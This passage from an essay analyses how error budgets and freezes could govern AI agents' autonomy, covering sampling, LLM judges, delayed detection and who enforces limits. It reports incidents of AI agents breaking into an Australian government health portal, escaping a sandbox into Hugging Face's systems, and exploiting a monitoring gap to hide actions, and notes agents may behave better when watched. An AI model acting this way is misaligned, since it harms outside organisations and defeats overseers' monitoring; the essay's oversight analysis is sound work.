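If reviewers check 400 randomly chosen decisions and find two bad ones (0.5%), the best estimate for the whole window is 100 bad decisions, exactly the agent's budget. But the 95% range for the true total is roughly 12 to 360, so the company may have used anywhere from about an eighth of its budget to more than three times its budget. Under the thresholds in the billing example, a total at the low end would mean considering new permissions for the agent, while one at the high end would mean having an employee approve everything it does.

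A larger sample helps, but reviewers' time soon becomes the limit. If each check takes three minutes and the sample always contains 0.5% bad decisions, the figures are:

| Decisions checked | Bad ones found | Likely range for all 20,000 | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 12 to 360 | 20 hours |
| 1,000 | 5 | 33 to 230 | 50 hours |
| 4,000 | 20 | 65 to 150 | 200 hours |
| 20,000 | 100 | Exactly 100 | 1,000 hours |

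Checking 4,000 decisions takes more than one person's full working time over the four weeks. That sample could show that an agent with 40 bad decisions was within its budget, but not whether an agent closer to the limit was. The smallest sample, 400 decisions, can easily miss an agent that exceeded its budget. If the agent had made 200 bad decisions, twice its allowance, the sample would still contain two or fewer of them nearly a quarter of the time.

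Many companies will want a language model to check every decision. Rabanser and colleagues used one to find rule-breaking in their experiments and list this as a limitation, since the judge makes mistakes too. Those mistakes matter most when bad decisions are rare. Suppose an agent makes 20,000 decisions in a window with a budget of 100 bad ones, and the judge catches 90% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If the agent has made 100 bad decisions, the judge flags 90 of them and 199 good ones, so a company that counted every flag as a bad decision would think the agent had used nearly three times its budget. If the agent has made only 40, the judge flags about 236 decisions. An ordinary window therefore produces only 53 fewer flags than a spent budget, and an increase in the judge's false alarm rate from 1% to 1.3% would add 60.

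People can correct this by checking only what the judge flags. In the example, they would spend about 14 hours on 289 decisions and confirm 90 bad ones, close to the true total of 100. They still wouldn't know how many the judge missed. If it catches only half of the bad decisions, reviewers will confirm 50, and the company will believe half of its budget is left when none is. The company can estimate the misses by planting known errors among the decisions, as Weber and Taneja recommend for human reviewers. For common mistakes with a clear definition, such as wrong refunds, a judge, a few hours of checking and some planted errors should give a usable count.

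### Proving that a failure is rare

For the most serious failures, the company hopes to find none at all, and then it has to work out what a clean record proves. If an agent fails with probability p at each decision, the chance that it makes n decisions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run that long would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

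To show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate of serious failures is below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 decisions without one. This figure is 3 divided by the target rate, where 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded. If one serious failure occurs along the way, the company needs about 47,000 decisions in total.

Google's example service, with 2.5 million requests a day, handles 30,000 requests in 17 minutes. The billing agent would need six weeks to reach 30,000 checked decisions, even if somebody checked every one. If reviewers check only 400 in each four-week window, they will need 75 windows, or nearly six years. The company will surely have changed the model before then, and the old model's clean record is weak evidence about its replacement.

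The same rule sets a minimum sample for the ordinary budget. After 400 checks that find no bad decisions, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 150 bad decisions in the window, which is over the budget of 100. To show that the budget is intact, reviewers would have to check at least 600 decisions and find nothing wrong.

Other industries can't use counting to prove that failures are rare either. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours without one to demonstrate. Regulators therefore also have to look at the design.

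### Failures that come to light late

A failed request appears in the monitoring system within minutes, but nobody noticed one of OpenAI's break-ins for weeks.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. In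 *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways during training and evaluation that month.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after looking back over billions of training and evaluation runs. A quarterly budget would have closed on 30 June without counting it. A rolling four-week window would have stopped covering 19 June in mid-July. Under either budget, the agent's record would have looked clean for as long as the failure could have counted against it.

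OpenAI informed the responsible Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

A company could count a failure it discovers late against the budget for the period when it finds it. The budget would then partly measure how hard the company looked. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's total kept rising as its staff read old logs, and Prokerala puts the material under review at about 50 petabytes. A company that read its logs carefully would have to restrict its agents, but could keep granting them permissions if it never read the logs. It might also end up restricting a new model for something its predecessor did.

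Long delays seem to be common. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a list, kept by the cybersecurity company Manifold Security, of 59 public incidents in which agents did harm their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to the company's disclosure was 70 days, longer than two rolling windows. Detection was probably quicker, since companies may have spent time deciding what to publish, but the list cannot include incidents that nobody has found yet. Only 12% of the disclosures gave the exact model and version, which a company would need in order to count the failure against the right budget.

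Ordinary mistakes can also stay hidden, some more easily than others. Customers will usually complain within days if a refund is too small, but they have little reason to if it is too large. A company that relied on complaints would miss many of the errors that cost it money.

Detection can get much faster, though. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026 a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's new monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they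 got into Hugging Face's systems. Both results come from OpenAI, and the replay tested the system on an incident that its engineers already understood. They show that a company can promptly notice an escape from its own systems, but it is harder to notice a bad decision whose effects appear only in somebody else's records.

### Many failures from one cause

Web service failures can also happen together, as when one faulty release causes thousands of errors. The error budget still works because the team counts every failed request, related or not, and doesn't need to know why it failed.

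Related failures cause more trouble when a company uses the count to judge how good the agent is. If the billing agent averages 80 bad decisions per window and its failures are independent, it will rarely exceed its budget of 100. But if each misunderstanding spoils 20 decisions before anyone corrects it, an average of 80 means four misunderstandings per window. Six or more, enough to exceed the budget, will occur in about one window in five, so an agent that is good enough on average would regularly lose its permissions.

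Clean records can be misleading in the same way, because 30,000 decisions may include far fewer tests of the conditions that cause failures. The billing agent's bad week began when the company changed its refund rules. A long clean run under the old rules provides almost no evidence of how the agent handles a change. If the rules change twice a year, the company would need about 30 trouble-free changes, or 15 years, to show that the agent mishandles fewer than one in ten.

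Giving every agent its own budget doesn't spread this risk when the agents share a model. If ten agents the size of the billing agent misread the same kind of instruction in the same week, all ten budgets will run low together. The company would then need 150 hours of checking a day, the work of about 19 people, compared with two people for one agent's bad week.

A capable agent may also behave differently when it can tell people are watching, so the decisions they check may be better than the ones they don't.

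### Counting something else instead

Defenders of error budgets can reply that Google counted unplanned downtime rather than the harm it caused. That harm can include unhappy users, lost trust, lost revenue, damage to the brand and bad press, and Google admits that some of these effects are "very hard to measure". It chose downtime because that made the problem manageable and worked for many kinds of system, though it knew the measure was rough, since a failed sign-up by a new user matters more than a failed background check for email. If Google could run its services on an approximation, a company can reasonably do the same with its agents.

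A company could count near misses, in which an agent came close to doing harm and something stopped it. It could also count the corrections people make to an agent's work and the actions that software blocks. These events, some of which are already among the CASE signals, happen much more often than the losses they stand in for, and a company can usually record them the same day.

Counting blocked attempts is most useful for rare losses, because engineers can estimate one tiny probability from two larger ones. Suppose software blocks 20 attempts by the billing agent to pay strangers' accounts in a window of 20,000 decisions, or one in 1,000. Engineers then test the block with 300 planted attempts, and it stops every one. By the 3 ÷ n rule, it misses fewer than one in 100. Multiplying the two rates suggests that an unauthorised payment gets through in fewer than about one decision in 100,000.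 Showing the same from clean decisions alone would take 300,000 of them, more than a year of the agent's work.

This calculation assumes that real attempts resemble the planted ones. A block tested only on single large refunds would have passed its test and still let through the ten small coupons that Chen's agent issued.

A stand-in measure also has to rise and fall with the harm. Downtime does, because users are roughly twice as badly off when a page fails twice as often. The number of blocked actions is less dependable. It can rise because the agent has got worse or because engineers have tightened the rules, and it can fall because the agent has improved or because it has found a route that nobody thought to block. If this number determined the agent's autonomy, anyone who wanted to increase that autonomy could do so by loosening the rules. The company would have to keep the rules fixed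 during each budget window and keep testing them with planted attempts at forbidden actions.

With those precautions, a company could probably run an error budget for wrong refunds and similar mistakes, which are frequent, easy to define and possible to check. For break-ins and unauthorised payments, it could budget only for attempts and other warning signs.

The Medicare breach had a warning sign of this kind, because the agent tried and failed to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it reached the portal. A count of blocked attempts on outside systems would have included that failure and given OpenAI a reason to look at what the agent was doing. But OpenAI would have had to decide beforehand to count failed attempts on another organisation's data against the agent.

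## What a freeze would stop, and whether the budget refills

Suppose a company counts its agents' errors correctly and finds that the budget is gone. For a web service, Google's response is a release freeze, and the case for it depends on how many outages come from changes. Thurgood puts the share at roughly 70%. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* breaks the causes down further, using a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017:

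| What triggered the outage | Share |
|---|---|
| New version of a program | 37% |
| New configuration | 31% |
| Change in users' behaviour | 9% |
| Processing pipeline | 6% |
| Change at a service provider | 5% |
| Performance decay | 5% |
| Capacity management | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

A release freeze stops new versions and new configurations, which together triggered 68% of the outages in Google's postmortem analysis. It also keeps the service in a known condition. Engineers can often end an outage by restoring the previous version, and the freeze then keeps that version, which worked before the outage, in place.

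The 70% is a share of outages, so it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from changes. *Incidents*, an engineer's review of failures at work, attributes only about a third of the impact to changes, and about half of that third to software deployments. The engineer warns that another sample might look different. At Slack, the workplace messaging company, changes triggered 73% of the incidents that affected customers, according to the company's *Deploy Safety*.

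The share also depends on how often a company changes things. If a service makes 1,000 releases a year, 7% of them cause an outage, and 30 outages have other causes, then changes cause 70 of its 100 outages. With only 100 equally risky releases, changes would cause 7 of 37 outages, or 19%. A company that makes five new grants of autonomy a quarter is closer to the second case, so a freeze on grants might prevent few of its failures even if each grant were as risky as a release.

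### Do freezes reduce outages?

The published evidence on freezes is mostly companies' accounts of their own experience. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large technology company, which it calls FAANGCompany, whose engineers submit tens of thousands of code changes a day. The company used to block all code changes during major revenue events such as the holiday season. The paper states, without figures, that this lowered risk and made developers less productive. The company now uses a more flexible system for assessing risk.

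Meta has kept its freezes but narrowed them. According to *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), experts at the company chose parts of the code to freeze and let other changes through. Even that was too broad, since editing a comment in a risky file does no harm. Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, has the same problem during live sport. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) tests whether the content of a code change can predict its risk, so that engineers don't have to block every change during a broadcast. It reports useful signals in both company and public data. All three companies accept that changes are dangerous but are trying to block fewer of them.

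A freeze can also postpone failures instead of preventing them. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) reports that when Google freezes a service over Black Friday or New Year, it expects unusually many failures the following week, as the held-back changes reach users. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter that collected 185 data points from readers on how technology companies handle freezes, warns of the same rush in January. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Code freezes* guidance argues that freezes are usually a sign that people don't trust the release process, and that smaller, more regular changes are safer. This is advice from practitioners, and a fair test would have to count failures after a freeze as well as during it.

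The largest study of release speed comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. It measured throughput by how quickly a change goes live, how often the team deploys and how fast the team recovers from a failed deployment. It measured instability by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident. It then sorted respondents into seven groups using these two measures and six others, such as burnout and product performance.

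Two groups, together nearly 40% of the sample, combined high throughput with low instability, and DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. Another 7% of respondents had low throughput and high instability, so working slowly doesn't guarantee stability. But the survey compares different teams at one time, and skilled teams may be better at both. It can't show what happens to one team's outages if it stops releasing for four weeks.

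DORA also found that greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput and higher instability. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, quotes DORA as comparing two people with the same traits, environment and processes, one of whom uses AI more. Bhati cautions that the result is observational and doesn't show that AI causes the instability. In a survey by Harness, which sells software-delivery tools, 58% of engineering teams reported more production incidents since they deployed agents, according to ITPro's *Agents have hit the mainstream in software engineering*.

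Slack reduced the harm from changes without a freeze. Its earlier manual checks had slowed engineers down and hurt morale, so it invested in software that detects a bad release and reverses it, ideally within ten minutes and before the release reaches 10% of its machines. By January 2025, the hours of customer impact had fallen 90% from their peak in February to April 2024, with the sharpest improvement after Slack introduced automatic rollback. Measuring from the worst quarter makes the improvement look larger, and Slack had no comparison group. Still, its experience suggests that undoing a change quickly can prevent much of the harm that a freeze would, if the harm stops once the change is undone.

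### What goes on during a freeze on grants

When a company freezes new grants, its agents keep every permission they already have. Whether that is safe depends on why they were failing. Here are four possible causes for the billing agent:

| Cause | Example | What a freeze on grants does | What would stop the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grant | The agent may now cancel subscriptions and cancels the wrong ones | Prevents further grants but leaves this one in force | Withdrawing the grant |
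| Model update | A new model misreads refund requests that the old one understood | Nothing | Going back to the old model |
| Unfamiliar input | The refund rules change and nobody tells the agent | Nothing | Employee approval until someone corrects the instructions |
| Attacker | A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to pay a stranger | Nothing, though it avoids giving the attacker more to exploit | A block or approval on the payment itself |

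In the billing agent's bad week, the halt on new permissions began on Monday evening but did not correct the outdated instruction behind the agent's bad decisions. The agent made 40 more over the next two days.

A company could extend the freeze to new models, prompts and tools. Microsoft's toolkit has an option to halt deployments that would allow this. The wider freeze would be closer to Google's practice and would prevent further failures from updates. But a new model may fix the problem, so the company would need an exception like the one Google makes for urgent fixes. If it rents the model from a supplier, it may not be able to keep the old version.

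Failures without a recent change are also harder to fix. Equal Experts, a consultancy, says that services can take up to 20 times as long to recover when no planned deployment came before the failure. Nobody is watching for trouble, there is no obvious time window to investigate, and engineers have nothing to roll back. Operators face the same problems when an agent fails because of an unfamiliar request or a patient attacker.

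A simple calculation shows how much depends on the cause. Suppose that a fleet makes E errors per window against a budget of B, and that a share s of them comes from recent grants. If the company withdraws those grants and makes no new ones, (1 − s) × E errors remain. The fleet gets back within budget only if

s ≥ 1 − B ÷ E

With 120 errors and a budget of 100, a freeze can bring the company back within budget only if recent grants account for at least a sixth of the errors. With 300 errors, they must account for at least two-thirds. If this share, s, were 68%, like the share of Google's outages due to changes, the company could recover from about three times as many errors as its budget allows. If s were 10%, it could recover only if it were no more than about 11% over budget. Nobody appears to have measured s for AI agents.

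### A hundred and twenty errors in one day

Suppose the fleet has a budget of 100 errors in a rolling 28-day window. It makes 120 errors on 1 March and none on any other day. The budget falls to −20, and the company freezes new grants. On 29 March, 1 March drops out of the window, and the budget jumps back to 100.

The freeze then ends, even if nobody has fixed the fault. If a quarterly price update caused the 120 errors, the fleet will make them again on 1 June. In the 64 days between the end of the freeze and that update, the company can keep giving more authority to agents that still have the fault.

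Refilling the budget over time makes some sense for a web service, because failed requests do little further harm once engineers have fixed the outage. If an AI agent sent customers' files to a stranger, its budget would refill on the same schedule, even though the stranger would still have the files.

Hilton and colleagues set two conditions for ending a freeze: the overspend must be gone, and the team must be confident that it won't recur. The rolling window tests only the first. Thurgood's postmortem rule helps with the second, because any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget triggers a review and a top-priority task to fix the cause, and this incident used 120%. The rule also applies when there is no freeze, so an incident of 30 errors would get a review even though 70 remained in the budget.

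But Thurgood's policy lifts the freeze when the service is back within its SLO, whether or not the team has finished that task. Google can perhaps rely on engineers to put a P0 ahead of all other work. A company that borrows the policy for agents could also withhold new grants until the corrected fleet has acceptably handled a replay of the 1 March inputs. The replay matters because the repair may be a reworded instruction, and nobody can tell from reading it how the model will respond.

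With a calendar window, the budget resets on a fixed date, such as the start of each month. In that case, 120 errors on 1 March freeze grants for the rest of the month, while 120 errors on 30 March freeze them for less than two days. Managers with unspent budget in the last week have a reason to rush a risky grant through before the budget expires. Once they have overspent, further errors bring no added penalty until the reset.

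Rolling windows mostly remove the advantage of one date over another, which is why Hilton and colleagues recommend them. But after the 120 errors on 1 March, the fleet could still make up to 100 more by 28 March without prolonging the freeze, because those errors would fit within the budget once 1 March dropped out of the window. If it made 60, only 40 would remain on 29 March, which would at least leave less room for new grants.

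Everyone also knows in advance when the freeze will end. If managers request five grants a week during those four weeks, 20 requests will be waiting. Approving them all on 29 March would produce the same rush Google sees after Black Friday and make it hard to tell which grant caused the next failure. The company could instead work through the queue at five a week.

### Using up what is left

Google treats a reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum. If a company applied this to autonomy, it would keep granting permissions until its agents made nearly as many errors as the budget allowed.

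Google's rule is based partly on users being unable to notice the extra reliability, but a customer can notice a wrong refund. If an agent makes 40 bad decisions instead of 100, as many as 60 customers are better off, and the company has no obvious reason to treat the improvement as waste. The argument for using up the budget is stronger for agents whose errors are trivial, such as one that suggests tags for internal documents.

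A fleet that runs close to its limit will also sometimes cross it by chance. If it averages 80 independent errors per window, it will rarely exceed a budget of 100, but at an average of 90 it will do so about once in seven windows, and at 100 almost half the time. A company that used its whole allowance would therefore spend much of the year in a freeze, even if its agents never got worse.

A faulty release uses some of the budget once, and then engineers reverse it, but a grant produces errors in every window while it is in force. Suppose 60 errors are unused and each new grant adds three errors per monthly window. Twenty grants will use all 60 every month unless engineers improve the agents. The unused budget therefore allows 20 new grants in total, though a manager who sees a full budget each month under Google's system may expect it to allow more every month.

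A company can also use the spare budget for something other than autonomy, such as trying a cheaper model or new instructions, and abandon the change if errors increase.

### Stopping, slowing and withdrawing

*Embracing Risk* likens a complete halt to "bang/bang" control, in which a controller can only be on or off, like a simple thermostat. It recommends gentler responses that begin before the budget is gone. Hilton and colleagues call a feature freeze a last resort. They suggest that a team that normally spends 95% of its time on features could split its time equally between features and reliability until the service recovers. The team could also pay for spare capacity, or appoint someone to analyse the failures and commit in advance to acting on that person's recommendations.

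The choice matters more for agents because existing grants keep producing errors. Suppose a fleet has 40 grants in force and each produces three errors per window, for a total of 120 against a budget of 100. The company had planned to add four more grants in the next window.

| Response | Grants in force | Errors in the next window |
|---|---|---|
| Make all four new grants | 44 | 132 |
| Make two | 42 | 126 |
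| Make none | 40 | 120 |
| Make none and cut each grant's errors by a fifth through repairs | 40 | 96 |
| Withdraw seven | 33 | 99 |

Slowing down or freezing only keeps the total from rising. To get back within budget, the company must either repair the agents or take some authority away from them. If it can't find the fault quickly, only withdrawing authority will work at once. Errors will probably cluster in a few grants of authority, so the company may need to withdraw only one or two.

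The company can withdraw only some permissions, for example by sending refunds above $50 to an employee and leaving the rest to the agent, much as Google's control software can downgrade a single request. The CASE rule already narrows agents' scope as the budget drains. But with a single threshold, an agent near the line could lose and regain a permission from day to day. In the billing example, the company could withdraw permissions when fewer than 25 errors remain in the budget and restore them only when more than 50 do. Hilton and colleagues similarly lift a release freeze only once a service has regained a buffer of 20% of its budget.

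A "silver bullet" gives product managers a limited right to release a critical feature during a freeze, for example before a conference. Each use counts as a failure and requires a postmortem. For AI autonomy, this right would need a time limit so that the agent doesn't keep the permission after the event.

Taking authority away is harder than refusing to extend it. The company may have already moved the people who used to do the work, and after the billing agent's bad week, it would need two of them back at a day's notice. Other software may depend on the agent answering within seconds, and customers get used to immediate refunds. Some companies also lack the technical means to do it. In the Harness survey, 76% of teams believed they could disable a misbehaving agent within 15 minutes, but only about a third had a kill switch, according to ITPro.

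Practicing a freeze would help. Slack found that engineers hesitated to roll back a release until they had done it often, and it now advises using the tools routinely, not only in emergencies. A company could practice with agents by returning one class of action to its employees for a day each month. It would soon learn how many people the work needs and which systems stop working without the agent.

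## Who would set, measure and enforce the limit

Whoever calls a release freeze usually faces someone more senior who wants releases to continue. To deal with this, Google has product managers set the SLO, the monitoring system measure reliability against it, and reliability engineers stop releases if they have the authority.

Dividing these duties guards against conflicts of interest. Product managers who kept the count could leave out awkward failures, and reliability engineers who kept it by hand could count harshly to hold back risky releases. Developers who could lift a freeze would probably do so as soon as a feature was ready.

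One company still sets, measures and enforces the limit. In Thurgood's example, disagreements about the count or the policy go to the chief technology officer, who is also responsible for delivering features. That arrangement can be acceptable when the company's own customers suffer the failures, because they will complain or leave. But an AI agent can also harm people who have never bought anything from the company.

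### Who may loosen the target

Google lets a struggling team loosen its SLO, which is sensible for a web service because the company bears the consequences of a bad choice. Google describes a typical business service with an external target of 99.9% per quarter, a stricter internal target, and a contract that makes Google pay penalties if it misses the external target. A manager who relaxes the internal target too far will therefore soon learn of the mistake.

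If the billing agent makes 120 bad decisions against a budget of 100, the company can end the freeze without repairing anything by lowering the target from 99.5% to 99.3%, which raises the budget to 140. If the bad decisions were wrong refunds, unhappy customers may still respond by closing their accounts. But if the agent broke into other organisations, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, the victims can't respond that way because they aren't customers.

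Google's method for deciding whether extra reliability is worth buying also leaves out losses to outsiders. In its example, the higher target is worth $900 to the company. If the improvement cost $2,000 and would also spare outsiders $5,000 in losses, the company would decline it because $2,000 is more than $900, even though the total benefit would be $5,900.

A team can reasonably choose its own target for clumsy replies, but the people harmed by a break-in, or someone acting for them, need a say in how much of that harm is acceptable. Google notes that designers of safety-critical systems typically build risk tolerance into the product's definition. A team under pressure would find it harder to change the tolerance if it were set that way.

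A company can also loosen a budget without changing the target by narrowing what counts against it. Google used to schedule regular maintenance outages for the site where advertisers manage their campaigns. It classed these as planned downtime, which its availability measure excludes. The outages did little harm, since most advertisers worked in business hours. A company could similarly budget only for agents that serve customers. Such a budget would not have counted OpenAI's agents accessing Australian government websites, because they did so during training and evaluation.

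### Whether freezes hold

Google warns that unless a company has agreed on a policy for spent error budgets, its SLO is just another performance figure to report and doesn't guide decisions. Executives can overrule even a written policy. No published survey seems to measure how often teams stop releasing after they spend their budgets, though several cover related questions.

McCoy and Forsgren (2020), in *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, surveyed 572 professionals as part of a collaboration between Google and the publisher O'Reilly. About 46% used SLOs, and about 90% of those took some action when a service missed one. The 90% figure excludes the tenth of SLO users who chose none of the listed answers, so the true share may be lower. The most common answer was non-disciplinary action inside the company, which 73% chose, and 55% chose only that answer. Such action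 could be a release freeze or a meeting, and the discussion of the results does not separate the two.

In McCoy and Forsgren's survey, 12% of companies with SLOs said that exceeding the error budget prompted them to review their SLOs. A team has most to gain from a looser target just after it exceeds its budget. A company using error budgets for agents could therefore allow a target to be tightened at any time but loosened only at a scheduled review, with the new figure taking effect in the next window. Many companies would first have to start holding regular reviews, since 46% in the survey rarely looked at their SLOs again and 9% never did.

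Pressure to release seems common. In *The SRE Report 2025* from Catchpoint, which sells monitoring tools, 41% of respondents often or always felt pressured to put release schedules ahead of reliability. Dave O'Connor, a consultant who worked in Google's SRE organisation until 2021, comments in the same report that the people who founded or sponsored a reliability group have often moved on. Its engineers may not realise that the company's attitude has changed. Their authority to stop a launch could therefore lapse without anyone withdrawing it.

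Catchpoint's *The SRE Report 2026* (2026) draws on 418 responses collected in July and August 2025. When asked which practices their teams use to detect or limit slowdowns, 24% named SLOs, latency budgets or error budgets. Dynatrace's *AI is changing the reliability game for SREs* gives a much higher figure for SLOs, with nearly nine in ten organisations using them on at least some systems and 55% using them widely. Dynatrace, which also sells monitoring tools, appears to have drawn these figures from a survey of 919 leaders of reliability and platform teams. Both results can be right, because a company can have SLOs and still rely on other practices when a service slows down.

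An unverified story in the discussion thread *Error Budgets Sound Great in Theory* shows how a freeze can fail. An engineering director writes that the company's main services used up their error budgets four times in 18 months without a single freeze. A vice-president overrode the first freeze because of a revenue commitment. The chief technology officer replaced the second with a short period of reliability work, which lasted three days. An outside payment provider caused the third failure, and the company took no action. The fourth time, the director's own account says there was a freeze after all, planned for a week, but it ended after three days when the chief executive asked about a feature that the board expected. The company also tried blocking deployments automatically. Managers demanded a way round the block after one day, and within a week every deployment had an approved exception.

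Someone who claims to be a chief technology officer replies in the thread that another company does enforce its freezes. That company can lose between $200,000 and $500,000 on one of its largest customers if it misses its uptime guarantee. A vice-president who wants an exception must ask in writing and acknowledge the possible penalty, and the board sees every exception granted. Nobody can check either account, though ericmustin, in *Notes on Service Level Objectives*, also reports hearing that product teams often don't care about reliability work when they are under pressure.

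If the reply is accurate, the freeze held because an executive would have had to answer personally for breaking it. An agent that harms a stranger breaches no such contract, so a company would have to create that personal accountability itself, for instance by publishing the name of anyone who extends an agent's permissions during a freeze, or reporting it to the board.

### Who could do each job for AI agents

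Five kinds of organisation or team could take on some of the work.

| Candidate | What it can see | What it can stop | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform team of the company using the agents | Its own agents' actions, logs and permissions | Any of those permissions, if it has the tools | Executives who want the agents to do more |
| The model developer's safety staff | The model, its training and its test runs | A model's release, or a customer's access to it | Executives who want to sell the model |
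| Outside evaluators | Whatever their agreement opens to them | Usually nothing directly, though they may publish | Their funders, and the terms of the agreement |
| A body that issues autonomy certificates | A test copy of the agent and the developer's evidence | The issue or renewal of a certificate | A government, a charity's board or shareholders |
| A regulator | What companies must report and what inspectors can demand | Whatever the law covers | Legislators and courts |

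The platform team is the closest equivalent to Google's reliability engineers. It holds the logs and the credentials, so it can count errors and withdraw a permission within minutes. Many such teams already do part of the job, and according to Dynatrace, 67% of SRE respondents are responsible for monitoring AI models. But they may not feel ready for it. In Catchpoint's 2026 report, only 13% of respondents were highly confident that they could assess and monitor the reliability of AI components, and 46% had slight or no confidence.

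In the same survey, 86% of directors were comfortable with AI-generated suggestions during an incident, compared with 64% of staff who manage nobody. Catchpoint cautions that distance from incidents is only one possible explanation for the gap. Still, if directors approve the grants and junior engineers deal with the results, the more comfortable group will be making the decisions.

A platform team could defend a grant cap more easily than an error budget, because executives would find it harder to dispute how many grants the company made in a quarter than whether a decision was bad. The cap is also easier for an outsider to check. Reviewing all 20,000 of the billing agent's decisions would take 1,000 hours, whereas someone could read a register of 40 grants in an afternoon. The register would have to describe each grant precisely.

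The developer's safety staff can see things that customers can't, such as how a model behaved in training, and they can hold back its release. But they have little control over what customers let the model do. If a company starts letting its billing agent issue refunds without approval, the developer supplies the same model as before and may never hear of the change. The staff have both this inside information and control over permissions only when the developer runs agents on its own systems.

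Safety staff can stop a launch only if they won't lose their jobs for it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on sensitive company information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. OpenAI disputed that description. The public record doesn't show who is right, but the dispute alone could discourage other staff from raising concerns outside the company.

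### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to test a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, and that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear when a company uses a new model internally, long before release. Many also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment, which a test of the finished model won't reveal. Apollo, a nonprofit evaluator, therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to do the work itself, but that doesn't weaken its point about timing.

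OpenAI tried a version of this from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers, and the devices OpenAI lent them stayed on the premises. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

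This monitoring gap is the most useful thing an outsider could find for an error budget. Any count would have missed hundreds of unmonitored actions, so the budget would have looked healthier than it was. The company's own staff might have found the gap too, but they would have had less reason to look for it.

CNA reports that OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. Companies want such terms because they worry that an evaluator's staff could take trade secrets to a rival. But the power to redact would also let a company remove an embarrassing failure rate.

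*An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, announces that a team from METR has begun to receive access like an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. The six-person team has company hardware, office space and almost the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto publication. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and it wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess.

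OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September, which was to match Anthropic in giving embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under a White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. He hopes the programme is a step towards fulfilling Altman's pledge.

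Evaluators need time as well as access. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The billing example suggests he is right that six people are too few, at least for counting errors. Checking every decision by that one agent would take 50 hours a day, and six people working eight hours each have 48.

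Outside auditors could do more by testing the company's count of failures than by making their own. They can plant forbidden actions among an agent's work and see how many the monitoring system reports. They can also check that the company has not changed its definition of a failure partway through a budget window, and compare the record of permissions granted with the permissions agents actually hold. A few auditors could do this for a large fleet of agents if they choose what to check and the company doesn't know in advance.

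Most evaluators are nonprofits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that nobody has settled who pays for their work. If the companies pay, an evaluator may risk its next contract by reporting that a company has used up its autonomy budget. A levy on all developers, paid into a common fund, would reduce that risk.

The arrangements these companies have described cover what evaluators may see and publish. In Google's terms, the evaluators would be checking the monitoring system, and someone else would still have to stop releases.

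### Autonomy certificates

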